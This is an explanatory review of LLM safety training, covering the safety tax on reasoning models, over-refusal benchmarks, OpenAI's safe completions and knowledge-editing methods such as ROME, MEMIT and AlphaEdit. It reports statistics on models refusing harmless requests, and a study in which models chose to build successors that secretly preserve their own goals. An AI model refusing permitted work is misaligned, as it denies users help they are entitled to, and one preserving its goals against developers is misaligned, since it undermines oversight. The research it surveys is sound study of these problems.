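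Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal becomes ten times as probable and the harmful answer a tenth as probable, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.49. It falls by the same amount if the refusal becomes half as probable and the harmful answer a 200th as probable. DPO can therefore make the preferred answers less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected answers falls by a larger factor.

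OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to think about a written policy before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the first stage:

1. Add the policy for the relevant subject, such as privacy, to a request, with an instruction to consult it.
2. Have a reasoning model write out its thoughts and an answer.
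3. Have another model, which can also read the policy, discard examples with unsafe answers.
4. Delete the policy from the request and train the model on what remains.

The model thus learns to recall the policy and apply it without seeing it. A stage of reinforcement learning follows.

### Ten minutes of safety training

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers often make one by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions to hard problems, then add safety training. Huang and colleagues added safety training to three reasoning models that other groups had built from the same chat model, Alibaba's Qwen 32B. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the data five times.

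"Safety Tax: Safety Alignment Makes Your Large Reasoning Models Less Reasonable" compares two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, which was created for the paper, the model's thought is always "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, which comes from earlier research, the model considers each request over several paragraphs before declining. Training on SafeChain took about 15 minutes, compared with ten for DirectRefusal, because its examples are longer.

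The table shows the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, in per cent. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
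| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model much better at mathematics but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but its safety tax was 30.9 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than the original chat model. SafeChain had a tax of 7.1 points and removed half of the harmful answers. AIME has only 30 problems, so three of them account for almost half of SafeChain's average loss, whereas DirectRefusal's loss is much too large to be due to chance.

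DirectRefusal also lowered the other two models' GPQA scores by about 15 points each. SafeChain's effects varied more. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain examples, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost eight points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

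Some of the "harmful" questions are mild. One asks for a Spanish swear word, and an automatic checker classed the correct answer as hateful and offensive. After SafeChain training, the model wrongly concluded that no such word existed. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. They note that DeepSeek's own safety training used reinforcement learning and might not cause the same losses.

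### Rewriting the examples

The small loss for the DeepSeek model suggests refusals do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by having a model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They kept the original example whenever the rewrite was too long or became a commentary on the task.

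The average reasoning score of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. Average safety was slightly lower with the rewritten examples, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Rewriting helped less with STAR-1, whose examples already contained careful reasoning about a policy. It recovered only 3.4 of the 17 reasoning points lost.

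In another test, the researchers kept the number of examples at 600 and increased the share that were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% when all were rewritten, which is good evidence that the style of the examples affects accuracy. Even with rewritten data, a larger model's average still fell substantially, from 68.4% to 60.1%.

The loss in reasoning seemed to disappear with QLoRA, a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With rewritten examples, average safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and reasoning improved by 1.4 points. This result needs repeating, because the QLoRA run on the original examples may not have trained the model properly. Its scores on three safety tests were identical to those before training.

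### Protecting other skills during training

Developers can also change how the training procedure uses the examples. Sun and colleagues, who explain the safety tax as interference between skills, remove the part of each safety update that would affect selected general skills. Their method, OGPSA, has three steps:

1. Calculate gradients on small sets of ordinary examples. Here, 200 examples represented helpfulness and another 200 truthfulness.
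2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1.
3. Subtract from each safety gradient g its component along every direction, which leaves g − Σ(g·u_j)u_j.

If the general skill lies along (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4), the update becomes (0, 4). For a small enough step, this update leaves the loss on the ordinary examples unchanged. The directions shift as the model changes, so the program recalculates them regularly.

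Sun and colleagues tested OGPSA on chat models rather than reasoning models. These are scores in per cent for Qwen2.5 7B after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO:

| Test | Before | Ordinary training | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (resisting harmful requests) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
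| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The model kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions, but its MMLU score fell further than with ordinary training. On Llama 3.1 8B, some of the loss was in safety rather than general ability. The model scored 45.8% on WildChat, a safety test, with OGPSA and 59.4% without it. In a comparison using supervised fine-tuning alone, OGPSA increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with 10,000 general examples mixed in, a common alternative, took over four hours.

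*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder correction for reasoning models. It changes the safety gradient only when it points against the reasoning gradient. For example, if the reasoning gradient is (1, 0), a safety gradient of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), but one of (3, 4) stays the same because it helps both goals.

They combine this with reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning problems together. A second language model, GPT-4o, marks each answer to a harmful request on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, the whole output is free of harmful content, the reasoning and the answer agree, and the answer offers useful advice. The researchers call these rewards verifiable, but the term fits the reasoning problems better, because a program can check a mathematical result or run code, while the safety marks are GPT-4o's judgement based on written guidance.

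For a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average on general tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. A version with 14 billion weights gained half a point on the general tests. Some individual test scores fell further. The smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and the larger model lost three points on MMLU.

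The method also worked on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while the share of its answers with sound safety reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. The training took 500 steps on 1,024 specialised chips, so avoiding the safety tax can require far more computing power than the short training runs that cause it.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

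The methods above all start from a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead added text to the pretraining data. Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive or harm people, and the researchers suspected that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. They generated millions of articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts well. These made up about 1% of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion weights.

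The researchers then gave the model scenarios with two possible actions, such as building a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly preserves the model's own. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. This was a rather easy test because the documents had been written for the same scenarios, but the share fell by a similar amount, from 40% to 6%, on scenarios without matching documents. Filtering out most text about AI reduced bad choices on the first set only to 31%.

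The effect persisted after ordinary post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. These are multiple-choice answers about imagined situations, so they show little about whether the model would refuse a request for help with a crime.

The average score on seven tests fell by two to four points, but the losses were uneven. When the documents were present throughout pretraining, scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, fell from 66% to 55%. Adding them only near the end reduced the average loss to about two points, but MMLU scores fell from 53% to 47%. Late addition also takes much less compute, because a developer can apply it to an existing base model. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences in score may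 be due to chance.

### Ability that a model declines to use

Mathematics and science tests do not measure over-refusal, so researchers test for it separately with harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest pairs these with similarly worded harmful requests. For example, a model should explain how to kill (stop) a Python process, but not how to kill a person. OR-Bench covers more subjects, and its hardest part contains requests close to the line between harmless and harmful, such as a question about homemade explosives in historical conflicts.

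According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), OR-Bench counts a direct answer as compliance. A statement that the model will not answer counts as a refusal, as does a reply that suggests alternatives without answering the question.

A model can learn to refuse from very few examples, but it needs more to learn which requests to refuse. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples could raise a model's average safety score from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Before this training, the model answered every harmless request in XSTest, but after training on ten harmful examples it answered only 30–52% of them. The full version of one dataset, R1-ACT, also contains harmless requests with reasoning about why they are acceptable, and a model trained on it answered 81% of the harmless XSTest requests.

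SAVeR² shows that safety training can make a model refuse more harmless requests even when its reasoning scores hold up. The table compares versions of the seven-billion-weight DeepSeek model. Over-refusal is the average share of harmless requests refused in three tests, and safety is the average of two tests. RealSafe-R1, SafeChain and STAR-1 are methods from 2025.

| Version | Over-refusal (%) | Safety (%) |
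|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3 | 96.1 |

SAVeR² refused fewer harmless requests than the other methods with high safety scores, but nearly five times as many as the original model. On FalseReject, the hardest of the three over-refusal tests, refusals rose from 8% to 39%. A user with an unusual but legitimate question would notice the extra refusals much more than a one-point change in a mathematics score.

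Recent commercial models now rarely refuse the safe requests in XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six of them, large and small, wrote refusals to 0.4–2.8% of these requests, but to 15–45% of those in FalseReject. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the filter, and retraining the model would not change that part.

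Results also depend on the test and the form of the request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found several models that refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, so a developer who used only one test could badly misjudge a model. Two automatic judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (correlation 0.99) but much less about whether borderline answers were harmful (0.36). Spoken requests lead to more over-refusal than written ones. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured average over-refusal of 66% for Gemini 2.5 and 49% for Qwen3-Omni, and rates fell when the models also received a written description of the background.

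### From refusals to safe completions

Training a model only to answer or refuse works badly when the same information can serve good and bad purposes. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same electrical details, needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. One request reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

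In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 with a different method, safe completions. The model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a reward

r = h × s

where s is a safety score and h a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 would earn 0.2, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to help as far as the policy allows. For the firework request, GPT-5 withheld the numbers but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

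OpenAI tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. It compared o3 with GPT-5, and then compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In the second, controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to ambiguous requests safer, while answers to clearly harmless or malicious requests stayed about as safe as before. The remaining mistakes were less severe, and the models were substantially more helpful.

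The controlled comparison is strong evidence that the training method caused the improvement. But OpenAI used its own policies to define what was safe, and gave credit for redirecting the user in its helpfulness score. Under OR-Bench's rules, GPT-5's reply about fireworks would count as a refusal. Both scoring methods are defensible, since the user received something useful but not the requested answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that likewise trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of simply refusing.

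### Costs in other languages

Developers measure most of these costs in English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether the costs are higher for people who use other languages. They translated harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and compared the answers of four safety-trained models with those of counterparts without the safety behaviour. A judge model chose the more helpful answer. The safety cost is the percentage of comparisons the counterpart won, so 50% means the two were equally helpful.

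| Model | English | Average of the other languages | Difference | Difference for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.3 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the safety tax is consistently higher for users of languages other than English, but this is clear in only two of the four models. For Qwen3, the tax was higher in English. They suggest that Qwen3's safety training often fails to take effect in other languages. That explanation is doubtful for Thai and Chinese, because the model's rate of unsafe answers was 6.7% in both English and Thai, and only 3.5% in Chinese.

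For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the judge preferred the safety-trained model on average in every language, so the "cost" outside English is a smaller advantage rather than a loss.

The gap for Gemma and Qwen2.5 is still a problem. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Gemma refused 22% of the harmless requests in English and 53% in Vietnamese. Refusals explain only part of the gap, because safety-trained models also gave less practical detail when they answered. On requests unrelated to safety, the gap shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. A developer who tests over-refusal only in English could miss most of the harm to Gemma's Vietnamese users.

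### Whether the tax is unavoidable

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning inevitably causes, and notes that the remedies it reviewed still left a slight loss. Huang and colleagues also thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training comes after reasoning training. The original SafeChain researchers, however, had reported that reasoning improved on some tests.

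A model can be both safe and good at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It attributes this to their ability to reflect on a request before answering. It also found that post-training and distillation can weaken safety, which fits the jump in harmful answers that Huang and colleagues saw after reasoning training.

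Poor data seems to explain most of the very large losses. When Xie and colleagues taught a model the same refusals in two wordings, it lost 39 points with the original wording and nine with its own. Training order also matters, though the evidence suggests its effect is smaller. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left the reasoning problems out of their safety training, the seven-billion-weight model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%, and 30.1% on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7%. Their results with reasoning problems included make it hard to argue that safety training must lower reasoning scores by much.

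Over-refusal is harder to avoid, because a student and an attacker can send the same question. Better training can reduce refusals caused by misunderstandings, such as those about Python processes, but when a request is ambiguous, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The policy inside the model

Training builds that decision into the model. OpenAI's older policy on crime required models to refuse anything that resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The policy it introduced with safe completions is based on whether an answer would make harm materially easier. It allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but a model trained under the old policy will probably keep refusing to give one until its developer retrains it.

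When a policy changes, a developer who uses fixed examples such as DirectRefusal has to find every example that contradicts the new policy and write a new answer for it. The model's stock thought doesn't show which rule led to a refusal. Updating is easier when the model is trained to reason about a written policy, because the developer can edit the document, generate new examples from it and have the automatic judges mark answers by the new text. The model's reasoning may also reveal an outdated rule. For example, when o3 refused the suspicious firework request, its reasoning cited a ban on instructions for using weapons.

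The developer still has to repeat the training when the policy changes, because deliberative alignment leaves the policy out of the request and the model relies on what it learned. A company could instead include the current policy with every request, so new rules would apply immediately. This would use more computing power for each answer, and the model might still follow refusal habits from its earlier training.

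## Knowledge editing: from ROME to thousands of edits

A developer can use knowledge editing to replace an outdated fact in a model's weights, such as the name of a company's chief executive, or to stop the model from giving a certain kind of harmful answer. Editing takes little computation. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), MEMIT, a widely used method, takes about nine hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, or roughly three seconds per edit. But each edit can slightly disturb other knowledge, and with most methods a few hundred or a few thousand edits can ruin a model.

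### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose right answer is Seattle. They then added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the original activation at one layer and one token, to see how much of the lost probability came back.

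Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

The feed-forward part ends with a matrix of weights, W. ROME treats this matrix as a store of keys and values. When the model reads a subject's name, it produces a list of numbers k, the key. Multiplying W by the key gives another list, the value, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. An edit has three steps:

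1. Find the subject's key, k*. The program places the name after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys.
2. Find a new value, v*. The program searches for a value that would make the model give the new answer, while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible.
3. Change the weights so that the key retrieves the new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

W′ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already stored. Nobody can list all of these keys, so the program estimates C from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, reduces the change along directions that many stored keys share. Λ is (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), the difference between the desired value and the current one, scaled so that W′k* equals v*.

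### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each key and value has only two numbers, and W leaves every key unchanged, so each value equals its key. The layer already holds two unrelated facts with the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). C then has 0.72 and 1.28 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The subject to be edited has the key k* = (1, 0) and should get the new value v* = (0, 1). This gives C⁻¹k* = (1.39, 0) and Λ = (−1, 1)/1.39 = (−0.72, 0.72). The rows of W′ are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

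| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), unrelated | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0.6, −0.8), unrelated | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.2) |

The edit worked, but both unrelated values also moved by (−0.6, 0.6), which is 60% of the intended change. For any other key k, this fraction is k*ᵀC⁻¹k divided by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, so it depends on how much the two keys overlap. ROME could not have avoided the damage here because the two unrelated keys span the plane. Real keys have thousands of dimensions and usually overlap much less.

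Meng and colleagues tested single edits with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model is unlikely to assign a high probability before editing. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was paraphrased. For similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer lowered this to 40.4%.

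### Many edits together

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands in one operation. MEMIT places the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix K₁ and calculates a single change:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

R contains the differences between the wanted and present values. C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. MEMIT looks for the best compromise between new and old values instead of forcing the new ones to be exact. In the example above, with C₀ = C, it would make only 58% of the intended change and would move the unrelated values by 35% of the intended change instead of 60%.

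MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. The first layer makes a sixth of the change, the second makes a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits in one batch, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the researchers inserted the same facts one by one with ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer to only 21.0% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%.

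*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines each change to directions that stored knowledge does not use. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds their null space, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. It then uses a matrix P to remove every part of the change that lies outside this space.

Suppose the layer in the example held only the key (0.6, 0.8). The free direction would be (0.8, −0.6). The edited key (1, 0) lies partly along that direction, so AlphaEdit could give it the new value. The rows of W′ would be (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), and the value for (0.6, 0.8) would not change. If the layer also held (0.6, −0.8), no free direction would remain and AlphaEdit could not make the edit.

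Real layers seldom have completely unused directions, so AlphaEdit also counts a direction as free if the sampled keys hardly use it. The protection is therefore approximate, and it is only as good as the sample of 100,000 facts. Earlier edits get weaker protection, since the formula discourages changes to them but does not rule them out:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

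Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches of 100. These are the results in per cent:

| Method | New answer preferred | The same, paraphrased | Right answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

A model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50% on each of these tests, because they only compare two answers. AlphaEdit is clearly the best of the three, but it still lost almost 22 points on similar subjects. Its advantage depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6% for the edited facts, close to AlphaEdit's 99.8%.

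### Damage as edits accumulate

These tests cover only the edited facts and their neighbours. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of wider damage. They applied four editing methods to three models and tested eight abilities, including mathematics, summarising and dialogue. With ROME, scores fluctuated but tended to fall as the number of edits grew. A single edit with another method, KN, reduced every score to nearly zero.

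Gu and colleagues concluded that the methods changed the weights too much and fitted them too closely to the new facts. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the changes that are largest relative to the original weight and sets the rest to zero. It reduced the damage and kept over 94% of the editing performance. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT withstood many more edits than ROME before collapsing, but each stage of the decline affected more of the neighbouring facts.

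AlphaEdit seemed to have largely solved the problem. Fang and colleagues found that Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tests through 3,000 edits, while the older methods had brought them close to zero after 2,000. In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer, in per cent:

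| Number of edits | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| 2,000 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| 5,000 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
| 10,000 | 97.8 | 69.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 |

All four models were at chance level after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may run out around this point. That would not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely, since further edits should leave even fewer free directions. Suresh and Hariharan also do not rule out a fault in the evaluation. The exact threshold is therefore uncertain.

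The decline in Llama 3 8B's general abilities is easier to interpret. Its MMLU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses the right requests, dropped sharply at about the same point. A developer who only wanted to correct facts could therefore also weaken the model's refusal training.

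AlphaEdit also fails on some newer models. It worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, but after 2,000 edits Gemma 2 2B correctly answered only 0.4% of the edited questions in one dataset, down from 10.9% before editing. Suresh and Hariharan think this is because Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward part, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for.

### Tests that made editing look easy

Most editing studies reported success rates close to 100% for single edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this success came from the way researchers tested the models. In the usual test, the model gets exactly the question used for the edit. As it answers, the tester feeds it the correct previous tokens instead of its own. The tester also cuts off the answer at the length of the correct one and gives credit for partly correct answers.

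Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". If a model gets the first name wrong, the tester still gives it "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to produce "Röntgen". The tester also checks only the first three words, so a model that would repeat the full name endlessly gets full marks.

Yang and colleagues built a test, QAEdit, from three widely used sets of questions. They took questions that a model had got wrong and edited the correct answers into it. They then asked the questions again with ordinary instructions, let the model write freely and had another language model judge its answers. Single edits to Llama 2 7B succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual kind of test.

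The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store new facts in additional modules instead of changing the original weights. The last two columns come from 1,000 edits made one after another.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
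| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME (improved version) | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

A single ROME or MEMIT edit still worked about two thirds of the time, which is useful if a developer has one urgent error to correct. After 1,000 successive edits, both methods had destroyed the model. GRACE preserved the model's other behaviour but rarely produced the new answer.

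Much of the gap between the two kinds of test came from letting the model stop on its own. In one comparison that changed only this, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. The edited models often gave the right answer, then repeated it, contradicted it or added irrelevant remarks. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then added that it ended at noon on April 2nd.

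Across the three models in the study, the average success rate after 1,000 successive edits was 9.3%, or about 3% excluding FT-M. Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B with different numbers of edits made at once. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, as its developers intended, but neither it nor FT-M reached 30% with any batch size.

Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit. Its high CounterFact scores come from comparing the probabilities of two answers, so the model did not have to write anything. Suresh and Hariharan asked edited models to write text, and the output was often incoherent even after 2,000 edits. They could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this, so AlphaEdit's success in ordinary use remains unproven.

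### Half a million real updates

Developers who want to keep a model current need far more than 1,000 edits. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a dataset built by comparing successive versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its 506,035 question-answer pairs are based on additions and changes between February and July 2024, or about 3,350 a day. The 3,000 edits that AlphaEdit can handle safely would cover less than one day.

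That comparison overstates what a developer needs, because many of the additions are obscure or concern old facts, such as Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor. But even a small selection would soon exceed the limits of the older methods. In tests on five models with seven or eight billion weights, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the pre-editing level within 10,000 updates. The study did not include AlphaEdit.

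Thede and colleagues compared these methods with retrieval, which leaves the weights unchanged. It stores every new question and answer in a database, finds the two entries most similar to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The models answered the stored questions almost perfectly, as expected with the answers in the prompt. They correctly answered 78.6% of reworded questions and 66.2% of questions written in the style of a character such as a pirate. Answering took at most twice as long. Accuracy on reworded questions about older updates fell as the database grew, because the search returned more irrelevant entries.

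Continued fine-tuning requires no extra computation when the model answers. With LoRA, it worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, after which accuracy fell to the original level or below. Thede and colleagues got better long-term results by merging a quarter of each period's changes into the earlier ones. Merging slowed learning at first but caused little forgetting. For a developer with thousands of facts to update, the evidence favours retrieval, or fine-tuning with merging if speed matters more. Editing makes most sense for a handful of corrections.

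### Removing harmful answers

Editing can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. It may use just one example, whereas unlearning targets a whole area of knowledge. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an editing method called DINM and a test called SafeEdit. SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, texts designed to trick a model into answering.

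A harmful request has no single subject whose key ROME could look up. DINM instead compares the model's activations for a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request and chooses the layer where they differ most. It then trains one weight matrix in that layer for a few steps to make the safe answer more probable. A second loss keeps the model's answer to an ordinary question close to its original answer.

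| Measure | Llama 2 7B, before → after | Mistral 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests not used for the edit (%) | 43.5 → 86.7 | 47.3 → 96.8 |
| Fluency | 6.66 → 5.28 | 5.34 → 4.58 |
| General knowledge questions (%) | 55.2 → 53.4 | 51.2 → 47.5 |
| Summarising | 22.3 → 20.2 | 16.4 → 13.0 |

The fluency score measures the variety of word sequences in the answers to harmful requests, and falls when a model repeats itself. Fine-tuning a single layer with an older method, FT-L, did less damage. It made 74.0% of Llama 2's answers safe, with a fluency of 6.44, but only 57.4% of Mistral's. DINM also adds a short instruction to every request, which may explain part of its success. Wang and colleagues say this instruction helps the model reject unsafe requests.

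The loss of fluency casts doubt on the safety scores. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied DINM to several models in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. Unsafe answers nearly disappeared, but many of the answers counted as safe were severely repetitive, such as "Car. Car. Car." An automatic safety checker accepts such answers because they contain nothing harmful. Stronger edits lowered the measured toxicity but increased the repetition.

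Dong and colleagues also found that the method was less effective when it targeted several kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and that it worked in other languages only with certain models. Before relying on such an edit, a developer should therefore count coherent refusals as well as check that harmful text is absent.

### After a change of government

Suppose Ms Berg replaces Mr Holm as prime minister of a country. A developer can edit the model's answer to "Who is the prime minister?" in seconds, without collecting a dataset or repeating any training. For one fact, this way of updating the weights takes the least work and compute.

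The edit may leave related answers out of date. The model's answers could still describe Holm as the current leader, Holm's party as the governing party or Berg as a minister. Cohen and colleagues, cited by Gu and colleagues, called these consequences ripple effects. Even the same fact stated in reverse needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues found that changing a model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question asking for Seattle's iconic landmark.

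An edited model may also generate false details that fit the edit. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. An edited model might similarly make up a career history for Berg that fits the new job.

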